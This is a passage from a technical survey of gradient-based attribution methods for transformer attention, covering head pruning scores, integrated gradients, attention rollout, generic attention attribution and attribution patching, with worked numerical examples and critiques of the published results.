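$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \xi_h} = \sum_i u_i \cdot r_i = \sum_{i,j} u_i \cdot (A_{ij} v_j) = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A_{ij}}$$

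A head's gate score is therefore the absolute value of the sum of its connections' weight-times-gradient scores, averaged over texts. Computing it for every head takes one forward and one backward pass per text. The score also avoids the ambiguity about renormalising, since removing a whole head leaves no weights to rescale.

Michel and colleagues found the absolute value crucial because, without it, a head's positive contributions in some texts would cancel its negative contributions in others. Connections within one text can still cancel. If one connection lowers the loss by 0.5 and another raises it by 0.5, the head scores zero. Zero is the correct first-order estimate of the effect of removing the head, but it hides two connections that matter. Because of the absolute value, a head that consistently makes the model worse also ranks as important.

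### Pruning heads

Before using the score, Michel and colleagues directly measured the effect of removing heads. They used an English-to-French translation model with 16 heads per layer and a BERT fine-tuned on MNLI, a natural language inference dataset. Of the 96 self-attention heads in the translation model's encoder, only 8 significantly changed translation quality when removed. In 4 of those 8 cases, the quality improved.

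They then cut one layer at a time down to its best head. In BERT this never lowered accuracy significantly, and the largest drop was 0.96 percentage points. But in the translation model, leaving only one head in the last layer of attention from the translation to the source sentence lowered the BLEU score, a standard measure of translation quality, by more than 13 points from 36.05.

They used the gate score to prune heads from all the layers together. They normalised the scores within each layer and removed the lowest-scoring heads first, 10% of the total at a time. The translation model could lose 20% of its heads and BERT 40% without a noticeable drop in performance, but performance fell sharply beyond that. BERT models fine-tuned on other tasks could lose 50 or 60%.

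This order also worked better than ranking heads by the measured effect of removing each one alone, which is surprising if the gate score only estimates such effects. The difference probably arises because the two rankings use different outcomes. The gradient is taken on the loss, which reflects small changes in every text, whereas the measured effects were changes in accuracy or BLEU, which for most heads were too small to distinguish from noise. Neither ranking accounts for redundancy, so two heads that do the same job may both look unnecessary.

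The experiment is good evidence that the gate score can identify heads the model can do without. It is weaker evidence about the remaining heads and the size of any effect. The ranking is also useful only after the model has trained for a while. In a smaller translation model, after one or two passes through the training data, performance fell in proportion to the number of heads removed, so most heads were about equally important. By the tenth pass, the model kept 85 to 90% of its score with up to 40% of its heads removed.

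### Integrated gradients

The gate score uses the gradient at the model's actual state, so it can miss a large effect when the output has flattened out, as weight times gradient did in the sigmoid example. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the simpler example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although $x$ is responsible for the whole rise.

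Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over a straight path from a baseline $x'$ to the actual input $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The scores have a property called completeness:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x')$$

This is the fundamental theorem of calculus applied along the path. It holds for any baseline, provided that $F$ is reasonably smooth.

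In practice, a sum over steps replaces the integral. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to get within 5% of the integral, though a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. They recommend checking that the scores add up to the difference in output, and using more steps if they don't.

### Scaling a layer's attention from zero

Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Attention Attribution*, applied integrated gradients to BERT's attention weights, with zero as the baseline. Let $A = [A_1, \dots, A_H]$ be the attention weights of all $H$ heads in one layer, and let $F$ be the model's output as a function of those weights. The scores for head $h$ form a grid, with one number per connection:

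$$\mathrm{Attr}_h(A) = A_h \odot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\alpha A)}{\partial A_h}\, d\alpha \;\approx\; \frac{A_h}{m} \odot \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F\!\left(\tfrac{k}{m} A\right)}{\partial A_h}$$

The symbol $\odot$ multiplies the grids entry by entry, and Hao and colleagues set $m$ to 20. The procedure for one layer is as follows:

1. Run the model on the text and record the layer's attention weights in every head.
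2. Multiply all these weights by 1/20, leave the value vectors as they were, and run the rest of the model.
3. Compute the gradient of the output with respect to each attention weight.
4. Repeat with 2/20, 3/20 and so on up to the full weights.
5. Average the 20 gradients for each connection and multiply by its original weight.

With $m = 1$, only the full weights remain, so the result is weight times gradient. Cui and Fan likewise describe gradient-based scores as single-step integrated gradients.

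Twenty steps can be too few. In the sigmoid example, the sum above is about 8% below the true difference, because it samples the slope at the end of each interval and the slope falls steeply along the path. Franco and colleagues, who use integrated gradients for a different purpose, take 64 steps and use the trapezoidal rule. This rule averages the slopes at the two ends of each interval, which would remove nearly all of this error.

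The scores looked quite different from the attention weights. BERT's separator token received large weights but small scores, which fits Kobayashi and colleagues' finding that the token's value vectors are short.

### Testing the scores on heads

Hao and colleagues checked the scores by removing heads. When they removed the two highest-scoring heads in each layer, 24 of the 144, accuracy collapsed. When they kept only those 24, accuracy was nearly 97%. Ranking heads by their average attention weight separated important heads from unimportant ones much less clearly.

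The 97% looks suspiciously high, because the best accuracy the paper lists for an intact model on any class in its four datasets is 92.79%. Hao and colleagues computed the scores for the correct label, so a high-scoring head pushes the model towards the right answer. If they chose the heads separately for each text, the choice itself gave the model information about the label. Testing only on texts that the intact model classified correctly would also raise the figure. Using the correct label may have exaggerated the collapse too, because removing the heads that most favour the right answer should lower accuracy more than removing the heads that most favour the model's prediction.

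Their pruning experiment is a fairer test because it fixes one ranking of heads in advance. They scored each head by its largest connection score in each text, averaged over 200 held-out texts, and compared this with the gate score and with the drop in accuracy from removing each head alone. Both gradient-based rankings did much better than the ranking by accuracy, and their results were mostly close. But on MNLI with only 10% of the heads left, accuracy was about 60% with the connection score, which uses integrated gradients, and about 40% with the gate score. Guessing among the task's three classes would get about a third right, and the intact model gets 82 to 85% depending on the class.

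The integration may not account for all of those 20 points, because the two scores also differ in other ways. Hao and colleagues take the largest connection and use the probability of the correct label, while the gate score takes the sum and uses the loss. A comparison with the largest value of plain weight times gradient would have shown how much the integration contributes.

The computation required is another reason to hesitate over using integrated gradients for heads. Taking 20 steps in each of 12 layers requires 240 forward and backward passes per text, while removing every head in turn requires only 144 forward passes and gives the exact effects. Integrated gradients saves computation only for individual connections, where the same 240 passes give 2.4 million scores.

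They also attacked the model by taking the words joined by the highest-scoring connections in one text and inserting them into others. Adding "with" and "math" to the second sentence of MNLI pairs cut accuracy on the entailment class from 82.87% to 0.8%. This shows that the words affect the model's output, but not that the connections do. With an unrelated word added, the second sentence may also no longer follow from the first, so some of the changed answers could be right. The attack worked less well on the other MNLI classes, where the three best sets of words lowered accuracy by 37 to 46 points on average, compared with 80 for entailment. They did not compare these words with words chosen by attention weight or at random.

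### Why adding up to the total is not enough

In the sigmoid version of the worked example, $y = 1.3$ and the model outputs $p = \sigma(5y)$. With all the weights at zero, $y = 0$ and $p = 0.5$. With the actual weights, $p = 0.9985$, so the total change is 0.498. The table compares integrated gradients with weight times gradient, the true drops, and Shapley values, which average a token's effect over all possible orders of adding the tokens.

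| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight times gradient | 0.004 | 0.007 | −0.001 | 0.010 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.230 | 0.345 | −0.077 | 0.498 |
| Shapley values | 0.264 | 0.327 | −0.092 | 0.498 |
| True drop, removing that token alone | 0.028 | 0.118 | −0.001 | 0.145 |

All removals here are done without renormalising, and the entries are rounded. Integrated gradients recovers the total that weight times gradient missed, but it overestimates token 2's effect by a factor of about three and token 1's by a factor of eight.

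The two scores for token 2 differ because $y$ moves over a different range in each. Scaling all three weights together moves $y$ from 0 to 1.3, which includes the steep part of the sigmoid near zero, so the average slope is 0.383. Removing token 2 alone moves $y$ only from 1.3 to 0.4, because the other tokens still contribute 0.4. That range excludes the steep part, so the average slope is 0.131. Multiplying each slope by token 2's contribution to $y$, 0.9, gives 0.345 and 0.118.

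Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, describe the two calculations in just these terms. The effect of removing one feature is also an average gradient multiplied by the feature, but along a path where only that feature changes. For a single attention weight, this gives

$$f(a) - f(a \text{ with } a_j = 0) = a_j \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial a_j}\bigg|_{a_j \to \alpha a_j} d\alpha$$

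No choice of path would produce scores that both match the three true drops and satisfy completeness, since the drops sum to 0.145 and the total change is 0.498. Removing a single token has a small effect here because the remaining tokens keep the probability high.

The mismatch can also go the other way. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 3$, with a baseline of zero for both. Integrated gradients assigns the whole change of 1 to $x_1$ and nothing to $x_2$, while Shapley values give each a half. But setting either input to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the single effects sum to 2, and $x_2$ has an effect of 1 despite its integrated gradients score of zero. An attention head can behave like this when a later layer needs information from two positions at once.

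Ancona and colleagues separate these cases with a measure called Sensitivity-$n$. A method satisfies it if, for every set of $n$ features, their scores sum to the change in output from removing that set. Completeness with a zero baseline is the case where the set contains all the features. Predicting single removals is the case $n = 1$, which completeness does not imply. Anyone testing agreement, as Madsen and colleagues define it, therefore has to check it for the removals they care about.

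Other arguments for integrated gradients don't close this gap. Several sets of axioms single out the method; one such axiom is that features with interchangeable roles and equal values get equal scores. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cautions that each of these results fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions to Internal Neuron Attributions* (2022) describes completeness as a full accounting of the change in the function's value, which is fair if the change is understood to be from the baseline.

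### Is zero attention a meaningful baseline?

Sundararajan and colleagues want a baseline that gives a near-zero output and contains no signal, such as a black image. For text, they replace the words with zero vectors, although these are not a valid input. Madsen and colleagues object that a language model trained to predict the next token never learned to treat a zero vector as missing information. They use their own model's trained mask token instead. BERT has a mask token for words but no equivalent for attention.

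Ouyang, Chen and Epps (2026), in *Timing-Aware and Interpretable Self-Attention for Event-Based Wearable Task Transition Detection*, argue that a zero attention matrix isn't neutral in an ordinary transformer, for two reasons. If one head is scaled to zero, the others still affect the output, so each head has a different reference point. The residual connection also carries the token vectors around the attention layer, so the model can still make a prediction with no attention there. For their classifier, which detects task switches from eye and head movements, they used a single head and removed the residual connection around it.

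The part about heads doesn't fit Hao and colleagues' formula, which scales all the heads in a layer together. It would also be a strange thing to object to if the aim is to estimate causal effects. When only head $h$ is scaled, completeness makes its scores sum to

$$F(\text{all heads}) - F(\text{all heads except } h)$$

which is exactly the effect of removing that head. Leaving the other heads active is what makes the total match the intervention.

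The residual connection matters for BERT because the model still has the token vectors and all its other layers when one layer's attention is set to zero. Michel and colleagues found that any single layer of their BERT could work with only one head, so removing a layer's attention may change the output very little. If the change is small, the scores in that layer sum to almost zero, possibly because large positive and negative scores cancel, and they can't be read as shares of the prediction. Totals also differ between layers, so it is risky to compare a connection in layer 3 with one in layer 9.

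The scores still sum to the effect of removing the layer's attention, so completeness holds, though Ouyang and colleagues sometimes seem to suggest otherwise. Their redesign gives every input the same reference output, but that output depends on the biases in the later layers and isn't necessarily 50%. The redesign also doesn't help explain an existing BERT model.

The path is a more serious problem for causal claims. At the first of the 20 steps, the attention weights at each reading position sum to 0.05, which no softmax can produce. Much of the average gradient may come from states like these, which the layers above never processed in training.

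Uniform attention avoids this, because every mixture of the uniform and actual weights sums to 1. Scores from this baseline measure how the output changes because the head weights tokens unequally. In the three-token head, moving from weights of one third each to the actual weights raises $y$ from 0.667 to 1.3, and integrated gradients gives the tokens scores of 0.267, −0.1 and 0.467. Token 3 now has the largest positive score, because its value lowers the output and the head gives it less weight than uniform attention would. Token 2 has a negative score, because its value raises the output and its weight of 0.3 is slightly below a third. These scores would be badly wrong as estimates of what happens when a token is removed.

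Franco and colleagues use a related path. They scale the attention logits from zero, which corresponds to uniform attention, up to their actual values and apply the softmax at every step, so every point on the path is a distribution that the head could in principle produce. They explain a single attention weight rather than the model's output, but the path could also be used for the output.

Integrated gradients gives a score of zero to any input that equals the baseline. *LIG* (2026) applies the method to the vectors entering an attention layer and uses the reading token's own vector as the baseline. The token's contribution to itself therefore always scores zero, so *LIG* estimates that contribution separately by rescaling the score computed with a zero baseline.

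### Can integrated gradients be applied to attention at all?

Cui and Fan say that the method "cannot be applied to attention maps". The network computes the attention weights and value vectors from the same features, so the two aren't independent, and Cui and Fan think this rules out integrating over the weights alone.

This is mathematically wrong. Integrated gradients needs a function that is smooth enough along a path between two points, and the output is such a function of the attention weights once the value vectors are fixed. The three-token example satisfies completeness to the last digit. The method also doesn't require independent inputs. It is used on images, where neighbouring pixels are not independent. Like Hao and colleagues, Cui, Cheng and colleagues (2020) applied it to BERT's attention, in *On Commonsense Cues in BERT for Solving Commonsense Tasks*, with the same zero baseline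 and 20 steps. They tested whether the model connects an answer such as "countryside" to the word "bird" in a question.

The objection is stronger as a warning about what the scores mean. They describe the effect of overriding the attention weights while the layer's values stay fixed, so they can't predict the effect of deleting a word, which changes both the weights and the values.

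## Combining gradient-weighted attention across layers

Hao and colleagues score one layer at a time, so producing a single map over the input requires merging the layers. The usual way is to multiply them together, an approach that began with a method that uses no gradients.

### Attention rollout

Because the vectors in higher layers mix information from many tokens, Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace attention back to the input:

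1. In each layer $l$, average the attention weights over the heads to get one grid $W_l$.
2. Add the identity matrix $I$ to represent the residual connection, which carries each vector past the attention. Halve the result so that every row sums to 1 again: $\hat A_l = \tfrac12 W_l + \tfrac12 I$.
3. Multiply the layers, from last to first: $R = \hat A_L \cdots \hat A_1$.
4. Read off the row of $R$ for the position the model predicts from, usually a classification token.

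The multiplication adds up the contributions of all the paths from an input token to that position. If the classification token takes 0.3 of its content from position 4 in layer 2, and position 4 took 0.5 of its content from token 7 in layer 1, this path adds 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 to token 7's score.

The residual connection's share is set to one half by convention and does not depend on the lengths of the vectors. In a 12-layer model, the path on which a token's vector stays in place therefore gets a weight of (1/2)^12, or 1/4,096, whatever the model does with that vector.

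Rollout would be exact, up to a constant factor, for a transformer with one head per layer, frozen attention weights and vectors that pass through unchanged. The output would be a weighted sum of the input vectors, and rollout would give the weights. But like a single attention weight, rollout gives no information about the vectors themselves.

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether the next verb is singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with an unknown-word token and recorded the change in the probability of the correct class. Rollout had an average rank correlation of 0.71 with these changes, compared with 0.29 for the final layer's attention weights. The final layer is a weak comparison, since the first layer's raw weights reached 0.69. On a sentiment classifier built from DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, rollout raised the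 correlation with input gradients only from 0.09 to 0.13.

Rollout scores are never negative and are the same for every class. For one sentence about an article on large systems, the model correctly predicted a singular verb, but rollout gave relatively high scores to both "article" and "systems", although the plural "systems" should have counted against the answer. Abnar and Zuidema also warn that rollout favours early tokens in models that process text from left to right, because more positions can attend to them.

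### Weighting each layer by gradients

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, kept the multiplication but replaced the averaged weights with scores for a chosen class. Their method uses layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts with a relevance of 1 on the class and passes it backwards through the model. At each step, LRP divides the relevance among the inputs in proportion to their contributions, so the total stays at 1.

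Residual connections can make relevance scores grow from layer to layer. If a connection adds terms of 1,000 and −999 to get 1, a relevance of 1 splits into 1,000 and −999. Chefer and colleagues rescale the two parts by their absolute sizes, so in this example each part gets about a half.

Let $P_l$ be the relevance that reaches layer $l$'s attention connections, and $\nabla A_l$ the gradient of the class score at the attention weights. The map is then

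$$\bar A_l = \mathbb{E}_h\big[(\nabla A_l \odot P_l)^+\big], \qquad C = (I + \bar A_L)\cdots(I + \bar A_1)$$

where $(\cdot)^+$ sets negative entries to zero and $\mathbb{E}_h$ averages over heads.

A few months later, Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, dropped LRP, which needs custom code for every type of layer, and put the attention weights in its place:

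$$\bar A_l = \mathbb{E}_h\big[(\nabla A_l \odot A_l)^+\big], \qquad R \leftarrow R + \bar A_l R$$

The matrix $R$ starts as the identity, and each layer, from first to last, multiplies it by $I + \bar A_l$. The result is again a product over layers, now of weight-times-gradient scores. Liu and colleagues call these two methods transformer attention attribution and generic attention attribution. In their sign test, the two had the lowest violation rates on transformers.

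Neither method halves $I + \bar A_l$. Halving doesn't change the ranking in rollout, because every row of $I + W_l$ sums to 2. But rows of gradient-weighted scores have no fixed sum, so the balance between the residual connection and the attention depends on how large the gradients are.

### The removal tests

Both papers tested the maps on ViT-base, an image classifier that splits each picture into 196 patches and adds a classification token. Chefer and colleagues masked the pixels of ImageNet validation images step by step, starting with either the most or the least relevant, and measured the area under the accuracy curve. A good map gives a low area when the most relevant pixels are masked first and a high area when the least relevant are. The figures below, in percent, are for maps of the predicted class.

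| Score | Most relevant removed first | Least relevant removed first |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, last layer | 34.06 | 41.52 |
| Attention weight, last layer | 23.99 | 45.55 |
| Attention rollout | 20.05 | 53.10 |
| Partial LRP, last layer | 19.64 | 50.49 |
| Relevance × weight, all layers | 18.23 | 52.88 |
| Relevance × gradient, last layer | 18.01 | 52.43 |
| Relevance × gradient, all layers (2020 method) | 17.03 | 54.16 |
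| Weight × gradient, all layers (generic method) | 17.32 | 54.61 |

The generic method does about as well as its predecessor, so the relevance propagation adds little. Combining the layers doesn't add much either. Replacing the last layer's attention weights with relevance times gradient lowers the first area from 23.99 to 18.01, and including all the other layers lowers it only to 17.03. Chefer and colleagues attribute most of their advantage to combining relevance with gradients rather than to multiplying across layers.

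The generic method's areas improve to 16.72 and 55.67 when the map is computed for the correct class instead of the predicted one. This confirms that the map depends on the class, although some improvement is expected because the test measures accuracy on that same class.

The generic method did especially well on LXMERT, a model that answers questions about images. LXMERT's accuracy held up even after more than 80% of the image tokens were removed, starting with those the method ranked least relevant. For the object detector DETR, Chefer and colleagues used the maps as outlines of the detected objects. The generic method reached an average precision of 13.1, compared with 7.2 for its predecessor and 0.1 for rollout. But this test compares the maps with outlines drawn by people, so it measures plausibility more than faithfulness.

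### Multiplying contributions by contributions

In a September 2026 preprint, Cui and Fan argue that the multiplication in the generic method makes no sense, and that the method works because the multiplication hardly affects the result. Their toy model is small enough to check by hand, with a classification token, two patches, and three layers of one head each. Each cell below lists a reading position's attention weights on the classification token, patch 1 and patch 2, in that order, so each column is one layer's grid $A_l$.

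| Reading position | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification token | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 |
| Patch 1 | 0.7, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.3, 0.6, 0.1 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 |
| Patch 2 | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 |

Each position has a vector of two numbers, and the output is the sum of the classification token's final vector. Since the model treats both components alike, we can add them at the start, which gives inputs of $x = (0, 0.03, 0.04)$. Each layer multiplies by $A_l + I$:

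$$x \to (0.007,\ 0.041,\ 0.054) \to (0.0383,\ 0.0731,\ 0.0806) \to 0.0955$$

The last step keeps only the classification token, $1.5 \times 0.0383 + 0.3 \times 0.0731 + 0.2 \times 0.0806$.

The gradient at a connection is the source's current value times the reading position's influence on the output. In layer 3, for example, the score for the classification token reading patch 1 is $0.3 \times 0.0731 = 0.02193$. The table gives the scores in the classification token's row, in thousandths.

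| | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | All nine connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 6.87 | 9.16 | 37.0 |
| Layer 2 | 18.45 | 24.30 | 61.9 |
| Layer 3 | 21.93 | 16.12 | 57.2 |
| Sum over layers | 47.25 | 49.58 | |
| Generic method | 48.26 | 50.89 | |
| True drop, patch set to zero | 43.86 | 51.64 | |

If the residual connections get scores too, each layer's scores add up to 95.5, the whole output. The generic method leaves out the residual connections, so its totals are smaller, but every score is still a contribution to the output. The gradient at a layer-1 connection already accounts for how layers 2 and 3 process the result, so multiplying by those layers' scores counts them again.

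Cui and Fan point out that the generic method adds quantities in different units. If a model predicts a length in metres, each score is in metres, but a product of two scores is in square metres. The map therefore changes when the output is expressed in different units. In the toy model, the products add only 2 to 3% to the plain sum. Multiplying the inputs by 100 raises the output to 9.55, an ordinary size for a class score before the softmax, and makes the products three to four times as large as the plain sum. Cui and Fan multiply the inputs by 10,000, which makes the products more than 10,000 times as large as the sum. Patch 2's score is then 1.8 times patch 1's, although the true ratio is 1.18 at every scale.

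In ViT-base the scores are tiny because the output is spread over 197 × 197 connections per layer. Across 5,000 ImageNet images, Cui and Fan found a mean score of 0.0000212 after averaging over heads, and only 1,066 of 2.3 billion scores reached 0.1. Removing patches in the order given by the generic method produced nearly the same accuracy curve as removing them in the order given by a plain sum over layers.

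The curves are better evidence than the mean. A ViT makes its prediction from the classification token alone, so in the last layer only that token's row has any gradient. Based on the mean, the scores in a layer sum to about 0.8. If the last layer is typical, all of that 0.8 is in one row out of 197, and products that pass through this row are much larger than the mean would suggest. Averaging over heads also makes the scores 12 times smaller than summing would. Summing is the more natural choice because heads add their outputs, and it would make the products far less negligible.

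The argument is weakest for LXMERT and DETR, where Cui and Fan again report tiny means. These models also have attention from one set of tokens to another, such as from text to image. To handle this attention, Chefer and colleagues divide each row of the accumulated self-attention scores by its sum before multiplying, because they noticed that gradients make the scores small. The rescaled rows sum to 1, so products with them are about as large as the direct terms. DETR also had 1,025 scores of 1 or more, and a mean over 26.5 billion values can't rule out problems in particular images.

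### What the plain sum loses

If the products are negligible, the generic method no longer traces content back to the token it came from, as rollout was designed to do. Each patch's score in the classification token's row then reflects what that token took from the patch's position, even if the content had arrived there from somewhere else.

In an artificial example, patch A has the value 0.01, and patch B and the classification token have the value 0. In layer 1, B attends only to A, so its value becomes 0.01, while A attends only to B and the classification token attends only to itself. In layer 2, the classification token attends only to B. The output is 0.01, all of which came from A.

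| | Patch A | Patch B |
|---|---|---|
| True drop, patch set to zero | 0.01 | 0 |
| Sum over layers | 0 | 0.01 |
| Generic method | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| Attention rollout | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The connection from B to A has a score of 0.01, but it is in B's row, so it is multiplied by another 0.01 before it reaches the final map. The generic method therefore puts 99% of its score on a patch with no effect. Rollout does better because it gives A as much as B, and multiplying its scores by the input values would leave only A with a score.

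In Cui and Fan's toy model, the generic scores are within about 10% of the true drops, but the model passes little content between patches. It also has a single head, no negative contributions and no nonlinear layers, so it leaves out most of the ways these scores could go wrong in a real transformer.

### Averaging heads, clipping and the MLP layers

Rollout averages raw attention weights over heads, which treats all heads as equally important. Multiplying the weights by their gradients before averaging corrects this to first order, because a head whose output doesn't affect the class score gets values near zero.

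The clipping step introduces another error. If one head's attention to a patch raises the class score by 0.5 and another's lowers it by 0.5, the net contribution is zero, but setting the negative entry to zero before averaging gives 0.25. A patch that mostly counts against the class can therefore have a positive score, and no patch can have a negative one. In the three-token example, the scores of 0.6, 0.9 and −0.2 add up to the output of 1.3, but after clipping they add up to 1.5.

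Chefer and colleagues clip negative scores to zero because they want only the evidence for the class. Clipping also prevents two negative scores along a path from multiplying into a positive one. A plain sum over layers doesn't have this problem, so anyone persuaded by Cui and Fan could keep the negative scores.

*What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) suggests that keeping negative values is useful. It proposes BiCAM, a two-sided map for vision transformers. To score the map, it removes patches starting from each end of the ranking and takes the difference between the areas under the two resulting curves. On ImageNet, BiCAM scored 0.382, compared with 0.369 for the next best method, AGCAM, and 0.269 for rollout. All of BiCAM's gain over AGCAM came from removing the lowest-ranked patches first (0.548 against 0.530), while removing the highest-ranked first gave a slightly worse result. This is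 roughly the pattern to expect from a map that can put opposing patches at the bottom instead of leaving them near zero. On two datasets with images of several objects, BiCAM was better in both directions, and rollout did much worse than the rest, scoring 0.148 and 0.181 compared with BiCAM's 0.463 and 0.441. The methods may differ in more than their treatment of signs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of clipping.

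Between the attention layers, a transformer has MLP layers, which process each position separately. These can amplify or erase what a position has received, but rollout ignores this effect. In the generic method, the gradients at each attention layer account for the MLP layers above it to first order, but the method still uses the identity matrix for everything else that happens to a vector between one attention layer and the next. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026), which uses rollout to study regression models, describes the result as propagation through attention, not as the actual evolution of the model's internal states.

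### Do the maps predict the effect of removing a token?

Recent evidence on rollout is mixed. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) compares attribution methods on several image models, using two measures of how well scores track the change in output when parts of the image are removed. Rollout scored −0.023 on one and −0.120 on the other, where 0 means no relation. Its maps on ViT-B/16 were stable under small changes to the image, but mainly because they gave nearly the same score to every part of the image.

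*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) reports a much better result for rollout on a small vision transformer. Removing regions in rollout's order gave a deletion score of 0.221 (lower is better), compared with 0.480 for a random order and 0.492 for Grad-CAM on the same model. On MVTec, a dataset of photographs of manufactured objects, the ranking reversed. RISE, which runs the model on many randomly masked copies of the image, beat both rollout and the last layer's attention. Users cannot tell in advance from rollout's construction which of these cases applies. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI classifiers, calls the method "empirically motivated and not theoretically justified", which seems fair.

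Several results favour adding maps across layers over multiplying them. In *SkipPLUS*, Mehri, Fayyaz and colleagues (2024) found that rollout can make attributions vanish because it multiplies small numbers in every layer. One rollout-based method did worse than random on ViT-base for this reason. The generic method avoided this on all their models, as Cui and Fan's account would predict, because the identity matrix preserves the sum over layers even when the products vanish. But it did worse than Grad-CAM on EVA Large, a stronger image classifier. Mehri and colleagues improved many methods by summing their maps over different starting layers, and often improved them further by skipping the first half of the network. *FocusViT* (2026) also combines gradients with a rule for skipping layers, and claims better faithfulness than earlier maps.

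Eggen and colleagues in effect tested the plain sum on text, because their gradient-weighted score from BERT's classification token is that sum divided by a constant. It did about as well as SHAP when they masked the top words, but SHAP was better at picking words that are enough on their own to reproduce the model's prediction. When they kept only the top 20% of tokens, the F1 agreement with the original predictions was 0.845 for the attention score and 0.873 for SHAP on SST-2, and 0.812 and 0.859 on IMDb.

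These experiments test rankings or correlations, and most of them remove many tokens at once. None checks whether removing a patch with a score of 0.02 lowers the output by 0.02, and there is little reason to expect this after head averaging and clipping. The results also depend on how patches are removed. Mehri and colleagues point out in the supplement to *SkipPLUS* (2024) that painting a patch black changes little if the patch was already dark, creates artefacts the model never saw in training, and lets the model still use the position as a scratchpad. They instead drop the patch from the input and keep the other patches' position labels. With this kind of removal, even inserting patches in random order restores the correct class quickly, because vision transformers still classify well when patches are missing. A good insertion score may therefore depend little on the map.

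Cui and Fan reject removal tests altogether. They give the example of a couple with a child, where the father would get all the credit under a removal test because there would be no child without him. This is a valid objection to treating the effects of removal as shares of the credit, and the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ raised the same problem for integrated gradients. But the effect itself is real, since removing the father would mean there was no child.

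Their replacement, cumulative asset holdings, applies integrated gradients to the patch vectors entering each attention layer and sums each patch's scores over all the layers. They evaluate it only by the numerical error of the integration, so they offer no evidence that it predicts the effect of removing a patch. It also seems to give higher scores to patches that the classification token draws on in later layers. If two patches contribute equally to the output, but the classification token takes one contribution in layer 2 and the other in layer 12, the second is counted in ten more layers and gets a much larger total.

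## Attribution patching of queries and keys

Attribution patching was designed to estimate the effect of a specific intervention, patching a quantity from a run on one prompt into a run on another. It uses gradients to estimate the result of every possible patch between the two runs, and researchers can check any estimate by carrying out that patch. They designed most of the scores discussed so far as maps of importance, and only afterwards looked for an intervention to test them.

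Nanda's *Attribution Patching* illustrates the method with the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which a model should complete with "Mary". In the second, corrupted prompt, Mary gives the bag, so the answer is "John". The output $f$ is the difference between the model's scores for the two names.

Let $n$ be any internal quantity in the run that the experimenter alters, and $n'$ its value in the other run. Then

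$$f(n') - f(n) \;\approx\; (n' - n)\cdot\frac{\partial f}{\partial n}$$

The left side is the measured effect of the patch, and the right side is the estimate, with the gradient taken at the unpatched value $n$. Both are changes in the output, so a negative number means the output fell. Weight times gradient has the same form, with an attention weight as $n$ and zero as $n'$. In attribution patching, $n'$ is a value the model produced on another prompt, which avoids impossible states such as attention weights that sum to 0.05. The patched value can still be unusual in combination with the model's other activations.

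Nanda patches values from the clean run into the corrupted run to find quantities that are enough to restore the right answer. Patching corrupted values into the clean run instead tests which quantities the answer depends on.

Attribution patching needs one forward pass on each prompt and one backward pass. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 attention heads, so patching each head at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so attribution patching uses about 30,000 times less compute. The difference is larger for smaller components. Patching each neuron of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, at each position of a 1,024-token prompt would take 2.7 billion forward passes.

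Nanda found the approximation decent for small components, such as head outputs, and bad for large ones, such as the whole residual stream at a position. He recommends using it to find candidates, then checking them with real patching.

### A saturated softmax

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, ranked every head's queries, keys, values and outputs by estimated effect and compared this with the ranking by measured effect. Many components with large effects had tiny estimates, especially queries and keys, which affect the output only through the softmax, where the gradient can be close to zero.

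Suppose a head reads from two tokens with attention logits of 8 and 0 and values of 1 and 0. Its output is the weight on the first token, 0.9997. If a key from another prompt lowers the first logit by 10, to −2, the weight falls to 0.119 and the output changes by −0.88. The gradient at the original logit is $0.9997 \times 0.000335 \approx 0.000335$, so attribution patching predicts a change of −0.00335, which is too small by a factor of about 260.

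The accuracy of the estimate depends on which run the experimenter alters. If the logit starts at −2 and the patch raises it by 10, the gradient is 0.105 and the estimate is 1.05, reasonably close to the true change of 0.88. But if the logit is 8 in one run and −8 in the other, the softmax is saturated at both values, and the estimate is far too small whichever run is altered.

The same is true of a token with almost no attention. *Whose Effect Is It?* points out that a small weight $\alpha$ becomes large only when its logit has risen by about $\log(1/\alpha)$, which is 8 for the second token in the example. The weight hardly changes over most of that rise, so the gradient at the start does not indicate the large increase at the end.

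In Pythia-12B, the largest open language model that Kramár and colleagues tested, many of the queries and keys that attribution patching missed had patches that changed an attention weight considerably. Saturation would produce this pattern.

### Recomputing the attention weights

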